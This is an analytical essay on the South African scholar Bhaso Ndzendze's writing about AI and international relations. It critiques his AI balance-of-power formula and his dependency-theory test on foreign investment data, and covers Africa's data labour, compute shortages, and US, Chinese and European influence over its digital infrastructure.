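# Bhaso Ndzendze on Africa, the Global South and the geopolitics of AI

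## Who Ndzendze is and how he sees AI

Bhaso Ndzendze is a South African scholar of international relations who works on trade, territorial disputes and technology. Since 2018 he has also written on how artificial intelligence (AI) shifts power between states and how that affects Africa and the rest of the Global South, the political grouping of poorer and formerly colonised countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. He is professor of politics and international relations at the University of Johannesburg and its Senior Director for Global Engagement, the titles he used in June 2026 in *The new national AI policy panel must consider higher education internationalisation*.

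Ndzendze grew up in Umtata, in the Eastern Cape, and earned his doctorate at the University of the Witwatersrand in 2020 with a dissertation on wars between East African states. *UJ's Dr Bhaso Ndzendze named one of the youngest Political Science HODs in SA* reports that he became head of his department at the University of Johannesburg in June 2021, at 25. He leads its 4IR and Digital Policy Research Unit. "4IR" stands for fourth industrial revolution, his label for the joint spread of AI, fast mobile networks, connected devices and related technologies. He is also a non-resident fellow of the Africa Policy Research Institute (APRI), a think tank in Berlin. APRI's profile, *Bhaso Ndzendze*, lists his subjects as digital policy, Africa-China relations and BRICS, the group founded by Brazil, Russia, India and China, which South Africa and later other states joined.

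Ndzendze's main research question is how territorial disputes affect Africa's trade, according to his University of Johannesburg staff page, *Prof Bhaso Ndzendze*. None of the five questions he set himself for the 2020s mentions AI; the closest concerns how such disputes affect infrastructure and internet cables. His focus on trade and war helps explain why he treats AI mostly as something states acquire, sell, withhold and fight over.

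His main works are two books written with Tshilidzi Marwala, an engineer and AI researcher who was then the university's vice-chancellor: *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies in International Relations* (2021) and *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories* (2023). He wrote the brief *What is Africa's Digital Agenda?* (2021) for APRI. His work on BRICS includes the book *The BRICS Order* (2021) and a 2022 chapter on how well the member countries compete in the fourth industrial revolution. He also writes for newspapers, often with colleagues. His Mail & Guardian page lists pieces on ChatGPT in the lecture hall, AI and psychology, and American engagement with Africa "beyond the digital cold war". The June 2026 article is about universities and South Africa's draft AI policy, which the government had withdrawn in April after readers found invented publications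 in its references.

### Old theories for a new technology

A theory of international relations explains in general terms why states act as they do, based on patterns across many cases. Realists argue that states rely on their own power because no government stands above them and they cannot be sure what other states intend. Liberals argue that trade makes war expensive and that democracies do not fight one another. Dependency theorists argue that poor countries stay poor because of their subordinate role in the world economy. These theories lead to different answers about whether China's rise will end in war, or whether a foreign data centre will help Kenya.

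New theories of international relations have tended to follow upheavals. Decolonisation led to postcolonial theory, and ecological damage led to green theory. In *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories*, Ndzendze and Marwala (2023) ask whether the spread of AI requires a new theory or whether scholars can adapt existing ones. They favour adaptation but leave the final answer to the future. They examine nine theories in turn and say explicitly that they are not trying to pick the best one.

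Liberalism needs the most revision. If automation lets rich countries make at home what they used to import, states will depend on one another less, which weakens one of the liberal reasons for peace. The other reason, that voters restrain leaders who want war, depends on voters being able to tell what is true, and deepfakes and automated propaganda make that harder. Ndzendze and Marwala also note the irony that democracies become a little less open when they block Chinese apps to protect open societies. For dependency theory, they rely on a statistical study of foreign direct investment, which is money that firms put into businesses or facilities they control in another country.

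They don't think any single theory is enough. They end the chapter on realism by conceding that anyone who relies on it alone will struggle to understand a world in which companies build the AI. In their conclusion, they judge the older theories better at predicting what states do to each other, and the critical ones (including postcolonial, feminist and green theory) better at explaining who gains and loses within and across societies. They recommend combining the two. This modest conclusion is hard to dispute, since almost any theory will apply to some part of a technology this broad. Their specific amendments to the theories are more open to dispute, and therefore more interesting.

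The most concrete is an "AI balance of power", meant to sit beside the usual counts of soldiers and warheads. For each country Ndzendze and Marwala add three things and subtract the rival's total:

balance = average innovation score + AI patents + technology's share of exports − the rival's total

The patents must have industrial or military uses, belong to that country alone and have been in use within the past ten years. In the worked example, a country scores 77 (7 + 20 + 50) against a rival's 60, so it leads by 17.

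The sum is unsound as it stands because it adds an index score, a count and a share as though they were the same unit. It gives them no weights, so whichever item happens to come in large numbers decides the result. The authors also contradict themselves about the sign, first saying that a positive score means the country is behind and then that it means the country is ahead. Patents are a doubtful guide in this field, too. By the figures Ndzendze has used, China filed 51.69% of the world's AI patents by 2021 and the United States 16.92%. Yet in the book, Ndzendze and Marwala note that AI patents succeed unusually often, which they take as a sign of lower standards and perhaps of a deliberate Chinese push for numbers. The formula needs rebuilding, but these objections don't defeat the idea of counting AI as latent power, the stock of wealth and skill that a state can turn into force.

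### Arms races, cyberattacks and the case for cooperation

The formula reflects a worry about an arms race. Ndzendze and Marwala compare China's 2017 AI plan, Russia's 2019 strategy and the 2021 report of the American National Security Commission on AI, and find that the drafters of each describe their own country as behind or in danger of falling behind. This is the classic security dilemma, in which each side arms because it fears the other's lead, and so confirms the other's fear. Ndzendze and Marwala place AI in the middle range of threats, serious enough to compete over but not yet a danger to any great power's survival.

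Ndzendze and Marwala are also suspicious of some of the alarm. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the American commission, and its members included business executives who stood to gain from public spending on AI. When such people announce that the world's leading AI power is unprepared, Ndzendze and Marwala are reminded of Eisenhower's "military-industrial complex". This is one of the better passages in the book because it gives a second explanation for documents that a realist would read as a state guarding its lead. A student of domestic politics may read them as an industry seeking government orders.

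In *AI, global dynamics and the implications for Africa* (Mail & Guardian, 2023), Ndzendze and colleagues from his research unit described the dangers of AI for a wider public. They expect autonomous drones and robots to blur the line between war and peace, and the leading AI states to acquire lethal cyberweapons. Their examples are mostly of ordinary hacking: North Korea's theft of more than $1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2022, China's alleged raid on the personnel records of American federal employees, and America's alleged break-in at a Chinese university that does military research. Their example of political interference is Russia's use of social media in the 2016 American election. They see AI as a means of doing all this faster and at greater scale. They add that better prediction gives the countries that have it an advantage in every decision, so a few countries could come to run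 world affairs while small ones are left out.

The book makes a more daring claim that information warfare resembles mutually assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could strike back. The analogy is weak on its most important point, the threat of retaliation. Nuclear deterrence works when the victim knows who attacked and can still respond, but a cyberattack can hide its author and disable the means of reply. Ndzendze and Marwala quote a 2003 paper by Matt Bishop and Emily Goldman in support, but the passage is about the temptation to strike first, before open hostilities begin, which is a reason to expect instability.

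In the newspaper article, Ndzendze and his colleagues are more hopeful that rivals can cooperate. Drawing on Stanford University's AI Index, they report that researchers in the United States and China wrote 9,660 AI papers together in 2021, five times as many as in 2010, while American and British researchers wrote 3,560. They conclude that the United States and China can set their quarrels aside when both gain, and they urge other governments to seek research partnerships of their own.

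The numbers support a weaker conclusion than that. The United States and China have the two largest communities of AI researchers, so one would expect them to co-author more papers than the United States does with a much smaller country, however well their governments got along. Co-authorship also reflects the choices of scientists rather than governments. The scientists were cooperating even though Washington had barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China five months before the article appeared.

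*Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* offers a stronger argument for the same hope. It comes from African Futures and Innovation, a forecasting programme of the Institute for Security Studies, a South African think tank. The programme's analysts put China about seven months behind the United States in 2026, which they count as parity. They argue that states bargain over a dangerous technology once neither can expect to win with it, as Washington and Moscow did over nuclear weapons. Cooperation then follows from fear rather than from shared research, as one would expect from Ndzendze's own realist chapter. The analysts concede that agreement may come only after a major AI crisis.

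Ndzendze has another reason for optimism, which he first gave alone in 2018 and repeats with Marwala at the end of their book. He argues that governments often start wars because they misjudge an opponent's readiness, and that AI would let them estimate it more accurately. The weaker side would then see that it was weaker and hold back, and wars that begin with a bluff would become rare. But the stronger side can also learn from the same estimate that it would win. An opponent can use AI to mislead as well, and the book's chapter on liberalism is largely about how AI makes fact harder to tell from fiction. Ndzendze and Marwala also expect conventional war to become less likely as conflict moves online. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ran counter to that expectation, and machines have since joined the fighting on the ground. African Futures and Innovation reports that in April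 2026 Ukrainian officials announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered to an assault by robots and drones alone.

### How capable he takes AI to be

Ndzendze and Marwala describe the AI systems in use as narrow AI, programs that do particular tasks well in settings much like those they learned from. General AI, which could do any mental task a person can, was "still theoretical" when they wrote, and they report that experts thought it "decades or even centuries away". They infer that AI cannot take over governance, diplomacy or military affairs. They also argue that AI should not, "at least yet", be treated as a separate level of analysis in world politics, alongside individuals, states and the international system, because people still control it.

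That estimate now looks outdated. One of the book's examples of AI's limits is a face-recognition program that struggles when the face turns sideways, a weakness of software trained for a single job. A single model now writes software, translates, drafts contracts and proves theorems without separate training for each. The change is even greater in hacking. When the American company Anthropic released Claude Mythos in 2026, it warned that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. African Futures and Innovation also takes seriously a forecast that AI will begin to improve itself in 2027, and finds it alarming even if the date is wrong by up to three years. Forecasters still disagree widely, but serious forecasts no longer stretch to centuries, and decades is now the slow end of the range. Ndzendze's view has also changed. In June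 2026 Ndzendze was writing about employers who believe they can hand graduates' work to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own.

The arguments that treat AI purely as an instrument depend on an older premise about what AI can do. If a system can plan and act for long stretches without supervision, it is again an open question whether AI is an actor in world politics, and the inference about diplomacy and command is open too. Assessing the balance of power from ten years of patents also assumes that the technology changes slowly. Ndzendze's warnings about cyberattacks, deepfakes, dependency and the concentration of power do not require these assumptions, and faster progress makes them more pressing. A country that owns no leading model is worse placed when such models can do most office work than when they can only recognise faces.

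Ndzendze and Marwala give one reason to be wary of the darker forecasts in the book's chapter on critical theories, where they write that postcolonial thought brings out the "Eurocentrism of dystopian views of AI". They take the argument from a 2021 paper by the philosopher Malesela John Lamola, which they summarise with approval. Lamola argues that the idea of technology remaking or surpassing humanity comes from a specifically European view of what a human being is. Africans who adopt the resulting fears without examining them also adopt that view, which Lamola regards as a form of neo-colonialism. Lamola instead draws on Pixley ka Isaka Seme, a founder of the African National Congress, for an African account of technology's place in the human future.

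This is a fair caution about whose worries set the agenda, but it is not a good reason to discount those worries, because where a fear comes from does not settle whether it is justified. The book itself includes African grounds for concern. Just before they cite Lamola, Ndzendze and Marwala cite the South African jurist Christof Heyns, who argued from ubuntu, the ethic of shared humanity found in many African cultures, that people must never hand decisions over life and death to machines, however efficient they become. In an earlier chapter they quote Jennifer Gibson on Pakistan and Yemen, where algorithms already help to decide who looks suspicious to American drone operators.

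## Does AI keep Africa dependent on richer countries?

Dependency theory began in the mid-twentieth century among economists who wanted to explain why Latin American countries, long independent and open to trade, were still poor. Raúl Prebisch, Hans Singer, Celso Furtado and Osvaldo Sunkel blamed the division of labour among states and inequality within them. Rich countries made industrial goods, and poor ones sold raw materials to buy them. Prebisch and Singer argued that raw materials tend to lose value relative to manufactures, so a country that keeps relying on raw materials has to export more and more of them to buy the same machines.

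Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a sociologist who later became president of Brazil, gave technology a larger role in explaining dependence. In a 1979 text that Ndzendze and Marwala quote in *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories*, he describes a "financial and technological penetration" of poor countries by rich ones that leaves the poor countries with lopsided economies and limits their ability to grow by their own efforts. On this view, the end of colonial rule changed less than it seemed to, because a country can be politically independent without owning the equipment its economy runs on.

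Ndzendze and Marwala also borrow a four-tier ranking of states. The centre-core is the richest and has the most direct influence over global institutions. The periphery core, the centre-periphery and the periphery of the periphery follow in descending order of power. The ranking captures only half of the original theory, because sorting whole countries into tiers hides the inequality inside them and the local firms and officials who benefit from their country's low position.

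AI could repeat the old pattern of dependence because the field is expensive to enter. Ndzendze and Marwala name two barriers, the very advanced education AI demands and the cost of powerful data centres. They also cite a 2010 model by Kazuhiko Yokota and Akinori Tomohara, in which countries short of skilled workers pick up only simple technologies from foreign investors. Such investment therefore trains few of the engineers these countries lack. Against this, they cite José Groizard's study of 80 countries between 1970 and 1985, which linked imports of technology to domestic investment, foreign direct investment (FDI) and protection of intellectual property. Governments have some influence over all three, so countries caught in this cycle would have ways out of it.

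### A test on twenty countries

Ndzendze and Marwala tested whether foreign direct investment (FDI) still follows the old pattern. They used the World Economic Forum's Technological Readiness score, which rates how readily a country's economy adopts existing technology, up to a maximum of 7. They took the ten highest and ten lowest scorers of 2009, replacing Angola with Rwanda because Angola's data had gaps. The high scorers were eight Western European countries, Singapore and Hong Kong, and eight of the ten low scorers were African. For each country, they compared yearly changes in the score with yearly changes in FDI up to 2017.

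They tested three propositions:

1. FDI rises in the years when a country's score rises.
2. High and low scorers differ in the FDI they attract.
3. Low scorers get no new FDI, however much they improve.

The last is their version of the Matthew effect, in which those who already have an advantage gain more, whatever the others do.

The results were mixed. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities move together perfectly, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and -1 means that one rises exactly as the other falls. Sweden had the highest correlation, 0.68, followed by Burundi and Zimbabwe at 0.61. Rwanda came out at -0.04 and Ethiopia at -0.30, while Singapore had the lowest, -0.67. Ndzendze and Marwala concluded that there is no permanent Matthew effect, because rich and poor countries were scattered through the ranking and low scorers that improved seemed nearly as likely as high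 scorers to attract more money. Yet their forecast at the end of the chapter is gloomier. They expect the periphery to gain countries and the core to lose them, other things being equal.

None of the twenty correlations is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With only eight yearly changes per country, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in either direction to be significant, and even Sweden's, at 0.68, falls short. (The chapter gives Sweden's p-value as 0.636, but a correlation of 0.68 from eight observations yields about 0.064, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.) The average correlation is 0.07 for the high scorers and 0.10 for the low scorers. Eight changes are too few to detect anything but a very strong link, so these results don't show whether investors respond to readiness.

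Ndzendze and Marwala also misread the lower end of the scale. They write that a figure close to -1 indicates no relationship, so they treat Singapore, the United Kingdom and Norway as the countries where investment had the least to do with the score. Singapore's link is the second strongest in the study, but in the opposite direction to the one they proposed. Finland and Rwanda are the countries with almost no link.

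The scores for 2011 look wrong as well. Nepal's jumps from 2.5 to 4.2, then drops to 2.63 a year later. Bolivia, Burundi, Chad, Switzerland and the United Kingdom show the same spike. Economies don't modernise and then decline that quickly. In places Ndzendze and Marwala call their variable the "availability of the latest technology", which sounds narrower than readiness, so they may have taken one year's figures from a different column. For Nepal, the 2011 score produces the two largest of the eight changes used to calculate the correlation.

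Their case against the Matthew effect relies more on a tally of what happened each year:

| Score | FDI | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell | Rose | 20 times | 11 times |
| Unchanged | Rose | 12 times | 18 times |
| Unchanged | Fell | 1 time | 3 times |

FDI rose in 12 of the 13 years in which the high scorers' scores did not change (92%) and in 18 of the 21 such years for the low scorers (86%). Ndzendze and Marwala take the 18 in the second row as a sign that money reached the low scorers more consistently, but the low scorers had more years without a change in score. The similar rates suggest that investment usually grew even when the score did not rise.

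The first row points the other way. Ndzendze and Marwala read it as showing that investors "withheld" less money from low scorers whose readiness declined. But the row counts years in which FDI grew, so it shows that rich countries saw FDI rise despite declining readiness almost twice as often as poor ones did. They did not have more chances to do so, since by the printed scores readiness fell 34 times in the high group and 41 times in the low group. At most, the row shows a mild Matthew effect. Even that needs caution, because the tally counts 13 unchanged years for the high scorers and 21 for the low scorers, while the printed scores contain only one and seven.

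Counting rises and falls could not settle the question in any case, because it ignores their size. An extra $10 million for Burundi counts as much as an extra $10 billion for the United Kingdom. The third proposition is also so extreme that one good year in one poor country refutes it. This test would miss an ordinary Matthew effect, in which every country gains and the rich ones gain most.

The chapter's tables contain better evidence, which Ndzendze and Marwala hardly use. Between 2009 and 2017, the average readiness score of the top ten rose from 5.88 to 6.23, while that of the bottom ten rose from 2.50 to 2.55. The gap widened while, by their figures, FDI grew by 188% in Rwanda and by 620% in Ethiopia, where the score rose only from 2.29 to 2.36. Investment grew without a matching rise in readiness, which is closer to what Cardoso described than anything in the correlations. Ndzendze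 and Marwala come near this point in their conclusion, where they suggest that the trouble may lie in how poor countries channel the investment they receive.

Very little of this is about AI, though. The score covers existing technologies of every kind, and the data end five years before the release of ChatGPT. The sample leaves out the United States and China, on which everyone else depends for AI, as well as Kenya and South Africa, where much of Africa's AI activity has since taken place.

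The forecast also doesn't follow from the data. Ndzendze and Marwala tracked a fixed set of countries from the top and bottom of a ranking, and none came close to moving from one group to the other, so they could not have observed the periphery growing. They warn that a low position may become harder to reverse if poor countries don't close the gap within perhaps a decade. That is plausible, but it needs evidence from outside their data.

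### Workers, minerals and data

Some of that support was available when they wrote. Arsenault (2023), in *Review*, written about the book for the website E-International Relations, objects that the dependency chapter omits the badly paid people who train AI systems, the near-monopoly of American technology firms, and the turmoil that rapid automation could cause. The objection is fair, and it also points to a weakness in the chapter's data. Dependency theory is about who does which work and who keeps the profit, but total FDI measures neither, so it can't distinguish a call centre from a chip laboratory that cost the same.

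Data work fits the theory much better, with labelled data taking the place of copper or coffee in Prebisch's division of labour. Before a model can recognise a pedestrian or refuse to produce abuse, people must label images and sort text, and companies often buy this labour where it is cheap. *Where does AI come from?* (2025), a study of Europe, Africa and Latin America, finds that data work is geographically spread out while better-paid functions such as branding and product design stay largely in the Global North. It draws on research arguing that leading firms deliberately keep their contractors from moving up to more valuable work.

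For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues worked with the African Content Moderators Union to trace the industry. They found 17 firms, with operations in 43 African countries and customers mainly in North America and Europe. They also surveyed 81 current and former workers. Of the 58 who answered the question on pay, 42 earned $500 a month or less, compared with a Kenyan average of $590. Of the 63 who described their problems, 54 reported severe emotional stress and 52 feared reprisals if they spoke up.

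The survey doesn't represent the whole continent. The union circulated it through its own network, nearly everyone who gave a location was in Kenya, and 67 of the 81 were out of work when they answered. Some of the company figures are plainly wrong, including a workforce of more than three million for an outsourcing firm called Africashore. The survey is more useful as evidence of how particular employers treated people, and it is consistent with other reports. Just Security's *Africa’s AI Strategies Cannot Say No* puts Kenyan labellers' pay at $1.32 to $2 an hour and says that more than 140 workers hired by the American outsourcing company Sama were diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder.

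Africans as well as foreigners profit from the cheap labour, since six of the 17 firms have their headquarters in Africa. Dependency theorists would expect this, because they also blame inequality within states. The workers don't want the work to disappear, but Pidoux and colleagues stress that the workers object to the conditions and want recognition as skilled staff. The Kenyan government has described the employers as investors who create jobs for young people. They do create jobs, but dependency theorists would ask whether any of those jobs lead to better ones. Of the 63 workers, 43 complained of limited prospects for promotion.

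Two years before the book came out, Abimbola, Ndzendze and Aggad (2021) had already noted in *What is Africa's Digital Agenda?* that Africans contribute to the training of AI, "albeit not always consensually", and that African countries supply minerals vital to digital infrastructure. Unlike Arsenault, they used these facts to help explain why African governments "have not been passive" in digital politics, since a supplier can bargain. Oddly, the dependency chapter omits this point, which could have served either as evidence of exploitation or as a reason to doubt that the periphery is helpless.

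Other African scholars have since gone much further. In the Mail & Guardian's *Africa must end the AI extraction economy now* (2025), researchers from the Universities of the Witwatersrand and Edinburgh write that Africa must stop being "the world's digital quarry". They argue that foreign companies capture and store most of the data Africans generate, then sell Africans services built on it. They compare this with Nigeria, which exported crude oil and imported petrol for decades until Aliko Dangote built a refinery. Research ICT Africa's *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI* (2026) adds concerns about exploitative moderation work, environmental damage and growing reliance on a few cloud providers. It also describes an "epistemic dependency", in which outsiders treat African languages and knowledge as raw material for their own models. An opinion article on the University of Johannesburg's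 website, *Africa lacks AI laws to protect culture and intellectual property*, argues that models learn from an archive about Africa written largely by outsiders, and then repeat its distortions as fact.

The oil comparison is the weak part of this case. A data set remains usable after someone has copied it, whereas Nigeria can't refine a barrel of oil it has already sold. Africa lacks the computing power and expertise to use the data, and keeping the data at home would not provide them. The people who supplied the data also go unpaid. The comparison works better for labour, because someone who spends a day labelling images for an American client can't spend that day on other work.

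A more familiar complaint concerns minerals. An opinion article in Daily Maverick (2026) traces African cobalt to data centres in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen, and criticises the continent's near-absence from the debate about the AI systems trained there. But cobalt is used mainly in rechargeable batteries, so the trade existed before the AI boom and would continue without it. AI adds to demand, but African miners and governments still sell on much the same terms.

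*The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (Africa Is a Country, 2026) offers a sympathetic criticism. It accepts that Africa is already part of the AI economy on subordinate terms, and so is not merely late to it. But it warns that talk of extraction can obscure the differences among Africans and imply that only outsiders have the power to act. A Kenyan minister who tries to attract outsourcing firms, a union that sues Meta and a start-up that builds models for African languages are all making choices that a theory can't explain if it treats Africans only as victims.

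### Africa's share of the machines and the money

Figures on computing power suggest that much of the world's AI industry operates without Africa. This is a different problem from the one implied by the extraction argument, that the industry needs Africa and underpays it. Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) puts the continent's share of global data centre capacity at 0.6%. In *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions* (Tredger, 2026), Boyd Chislett of Cassava Technologies says the share is under 1%, though Africa has a fifth of the world's population. Cassava has just opened a centre in Cape Town with 2,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Chislett says that 40,000 would need more than 100 megawatts of capacity, and that 40,000 is a small number in the United States. He sells this kind of infrastructure and so has a commercial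 interest in calling for more of it, but the scale of the shortage is not in dispute.

Limited access to computing power directly holds back Africa's AI specialists. According to The Conversation's *AI in Africa* (2025), about 5% of them have enough access to the resources needed for advanced research, while the United States and China hold more than 90% of the world's specialised AI data centres. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how researchers in poorer countries often have to join projects with better-equipped foreigners to get computing time and publish in leading venues. The foreign partner's resources then influence which questions the African researcher can study. Training more engineers will not solve this by itself, because those already trained lack computing power.

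Models that anyone may download reduce this dependence somewhat. A university in Dakar can adapt one to Wolof without training it from scratch, and the developer can't take back a file the university already has. But the *International AI Safety Report* points out that poorer countries still rely on North American and Chinese companies for such models, and copyright and privacy restrictions limit what researchers can build with them. Running a model for millions of users also takes data centres.

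Recent investment figures address the question in Ndzendze and Marwala's chapter more directly, because they measure dollars. *World Investment Report 2026* (2026), from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, puts global foreign direct investment in 2025 at $1.6 trillion, of which Africa received about $70 billion, or a little over 4%. Africa's total was a third above its average for 2010 to 2024, and investment in the least developed countries rose by 21%, so Ndzendze and Marwala were right to reject the idea that investors shut poor countries out. But the least developed countries received only 2.7% of the global total, and Xinhua's *Global investment recovers in 2025, but remains fragile, uneven* (2026) reports that twenty economies took more than 80%.

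Investment is shifting towards sectors in which poorer countries attract a smaller share. AI infrastructure, semiconductors, critical minerals and energy technologies made up 16% of the value of announced greenfield projects (new facilities built from scratch) in 2020 and 44% in 2025. Data centres drove most of the increase. eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, says in its summary of the report that low- and lower-middle-income countries attract about 10% of the investment in these strategic sectors and more than 20% in the others. If those shares had stayed constant at 10% and 20%, the shift between sectors alone would have cut the poorer countries' part of all greenfield investment from about 18% to under 16%. Their share of AI projects is probably below 10%, since the strategic sectors also include minerals, which many poor countries have.

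This is an ordinary Matthew effect, and it can arise without hostility to poor countries. Investors put data centres where electricity, customers and engineers already are. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns* that the African Development Bank came to a similar view in November 2026, warning that the continent was capturing only limited benefits from the boom. The scholars who write of a digital quarry put Africa's share of global AI investment at 1 to 1.5%, but they give no source for the figure.

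African countries may find it harder to escape being passed over than being exploited. Data labellers can strike and a government with cobalt can raise its royalties because buyers want what they have, but this leverage weakens if the buyers can leave or automate. Just Security reports that Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, abruptly closed its operations in Kenya and Nigeria in March 2024. Arsenault's complaint about automation matters most here. Ndzendze and Marwala discuss the return of manufacturing to rich countries in their chapter on liberalism, as a threat to peace. In dependency theory it would be a more serious problem, because cheap labour is one of the few things the periphery has to sell.

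Economists of the readiness school and dependency theorists disagree about how much of this Africans can control. Reuters' *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve* (2026) covers an International Monetary Fund paper in which AI adds about 4% to the region's economy over a decade if electricity, internet access and digital skills improve, and possibly almost nothing if they don't. That supports Ndzendze and Marwala's attention to how countries use the money they receive. A dependency theorist would reply that 4% is a modest gain for ten years of reform, and that a gain from using AI doesn't settle who will own it.

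## China, the United States and Europe in Africa's digital infrastructure

African governments buy most of their digital equipment abroad, and since 2018 their two main suppliers, the United States and China, have been in a trade and technology war. Ndzendze thinks African states should deal with both, and that neither power should make them choose. He never states this as a doctrine, but he implies it in two newspaper articles, one about Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, and one written for Joe Biden's inauguration.

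*Beyond the digital cold war* (2021), the inauguration piece in the Mail & Guardian, begins with the plans of Cairo, Johannesburg, Kigali and Nairobi to become "smart cities", which use sensors and AI to manage traffic, electricity and emergency services. Such cities need the most advanced equipment on the market, and Africa makes little of it. Most of this equipment came from the United States, but Chinese companies were making it faster and selling it for less. Ndzendze complains that African states had at times felt obliged to slow their purchases from China "for no reason other than US pressure".

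Ndzendze's objection to Donald Trump's campaign against Huawei is that Washington acted alone and so cut short a debate about security that the rest of the world needed to have. He doesn't take China's side, writing that questions linger about both Chinese and American technology. He also mentions the firewall that kept Google, Facebook and WhatsApp out of mainland China long before Trump took office.

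Ndzendze put the American share of the world's hyperscale data centres, the very large ones behind cloud computing, at about 40% in January 2021, and China's at 9%. Those figures cover large data centres of every kind. Together, the two countries control a much larger share of specialised AI data centres, so a government that avoids one of them has few alternatives to the other.

The claim about American pressure is less well supported, because he names no country that slowed its purchases. Eight months later, Abimbola and colleagues, including Ndzendze, wrote in their APRI brief that many African countries had ignored the pressure and sought closer digital ties with China. The two claims could be true of different countries. The brief's best-known figure, that Huawei had built up to 70% of Africa's 4G base stations by 2021, doesn't show whether purchases slowed, because it combines stations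 built before and after the American campaign began.

### Two proposals from 2020 and 2021

In July 2020, Ndzendze argued in *Huawei-Google clash is an opportunity for African search engines* (2020) that African developers, with money from governments and large companies, could offer Huawei a replacement for Google's search engine. Google had been the default on Huawei's phones until May 2019, when Trump issued an order that cut Huawei off from Google's version of Android on new devices. Nearly a third of South Africa's smartphones were Huawei's, and Google handled about 98% of the country's searches. Huawei's own search engine compared badly with Google's, and the Chinese search company Baidu had struggled abroad. Ndzendze added that an African replacement could keep the resulting data at home, where it would support local advertising and research.

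Ndzendze was impatient with African governments. He wrote that they had spent the trade war voicing support for China when they could have been selling it farm products to replace the American ones its tariffs were keeping out.

No African search engine replaced Google, which still dominates search on the continent. Huawei put its own search engine, Petal Search, on its phones. In his proposal, Ndzendze underestimated what a search engine needs, including an index of the web and an enormous stream of queries to learn from. Yandex, the Russian company Huawei was already talking to, had both. But he was right that the default setting often decides which product wins, which is why Google paid Apple $9 billion in 2017 to be the default search engine on its devices. Chinese companies have since used the same method to spread AI in Africa.

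Ndzendze also proposed that the United States take account of e-commerce when renewing the African Growth and Opportunity Act (AGOA), which lets eligible sub-Saharan countries export many goods there duty-free. In 2021, the Act was due to expire in 2025. Forecasters expected e-commerce to bring in $41 billion a year in Africa by then, and African governments feared losing revenue as their citizens moved to online shops and digital media.

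Congress let the Act lapse in 2025. It revived the Act for a year in February 2026, according to allAfrica's *The U.S. Bought Time on AGOA. Now it Needs a Strategy* (2026). In September Congress extended it to the end of 2028, and Trump signed the bill, Law360's *US Extends Trade Programs With African Countries, Haiti* reports. The extension makes no substantive policy changes, according to allAfrica's *U.S. Congress Clears AGOA Extension Through 2028* (2026), so Ndzendze's proposal has not been adopted so far. In Elimian's *US-Africa trade pact extended* (2026), Oge Onubogu of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, says that two more years don't give African businesses the certainty they need to invest. China, meanwhile, has given 53 African countries duty-free access.

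AGOA was poorly suited to the idea anyway, because it is a concession that Congress grants on its own conditions, and no African government negotiates the text. If Congress had added rules on e-commerce, they might well have limited African taxes on American platforms, the opposite of what the governments Ndzendze discusses wanted.

### Chinese masts, European rules

In the APRI brief, Ndzendze and his co-authors add the European Union as a third power. China supplies much of the hardware, while the EU shapes the rules, mainly through aid and treaties. In 2021 the EU was giving Africa about €20 billion a year in development assistance. It had also just set aside €82.5 million for six projects with a digital or space component, including €8 million for an Africa-Europe digital hub that African countries had not yet approved. The European Commission said openly that it wanted to promote its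 digital standards abroad.

The main example Abimbola and colleagues give is Article 15 of the EU's partnership agreement with the African, Caribbean and Pacific states, which deals with the processing of personal data. The article takes its wording from the preamble of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the agreement also borrows the GDPR's definitions. A government that signs is promising to protect data in European terms, so it must pass matching laws and pay people to enforce them. Abimbola and colleagues call this a de facto obligation to comply with the GDPR, at a time when, by their count, only South Africa had a comparable legal framework. Their count was strict, since Kenya had passed a data protection act in 2019. The two sides signed the agreement in Samoa in November 2023.

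"Comply" is too strong, because a treaty can borrow a law's definitions without its fines and procedures. But Article 15 turns language from a European preamble, which explains the law and creates no duties of its own, into a commitment by African governments.

The authors have several reasons for thinking that imported rules can do harm, the most persuasive of which is timing. African states were still negotiating e-commerce rules for the African Continental Free Trade Area, their planned single market, and the treaty would commit them to Europe's rules before they had agreed on their own. Enforcement would also be expensive. If some governments copied Europe while others copied China or the United States, African standards would diverge, and governments would find it easier to abandon rules they had not written.

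The worry about divergence does not apply well to Article 15. Nearly every country south of the Sahara belongs to the group that negotiated the treaty, so a common European template could bring their laws closer together. The authors also warn that outside rules can stifle local innovation, but give no example of an African company harmed by such a rule.

### Surveillance and lock-in

Critics of Chinese equipment fear that Beijing will use it for espionage and that African governments will use it to watch their own citizens. The American campaign against Huawei stressed espionage, but the Kenyan researcher Cliff Mboya told a 2022 webinar that African policymakers were not persuaded, as reported in the Mail & Guardian's *China vs the US*. *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa* reports that China's Digital Silk Road, its programme for building digital infrastructure abroad,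 packages surveillance technology with 5G and payment systems. By March 2025, about 52 African countries had signed agreements with China.

Bulelani Jili, a researcher who has studied how these systems are introduced, says on the U.S.-China Nexus Podcast's *Chinese Technology in Africa* (2025) that they are presented to governments as "almost a panacea", with too little attention to weak state capacity and missing data protection laws. This is a serious criticism, but much of it applies to the governments buying the systems, since a police force under no legal limits can misuse American cameras too. The remedy is a data protection law with someone to enforce it. Article 15 calls for roughly this, but Ndzendze and his co-authors treat it mainly as a burden.

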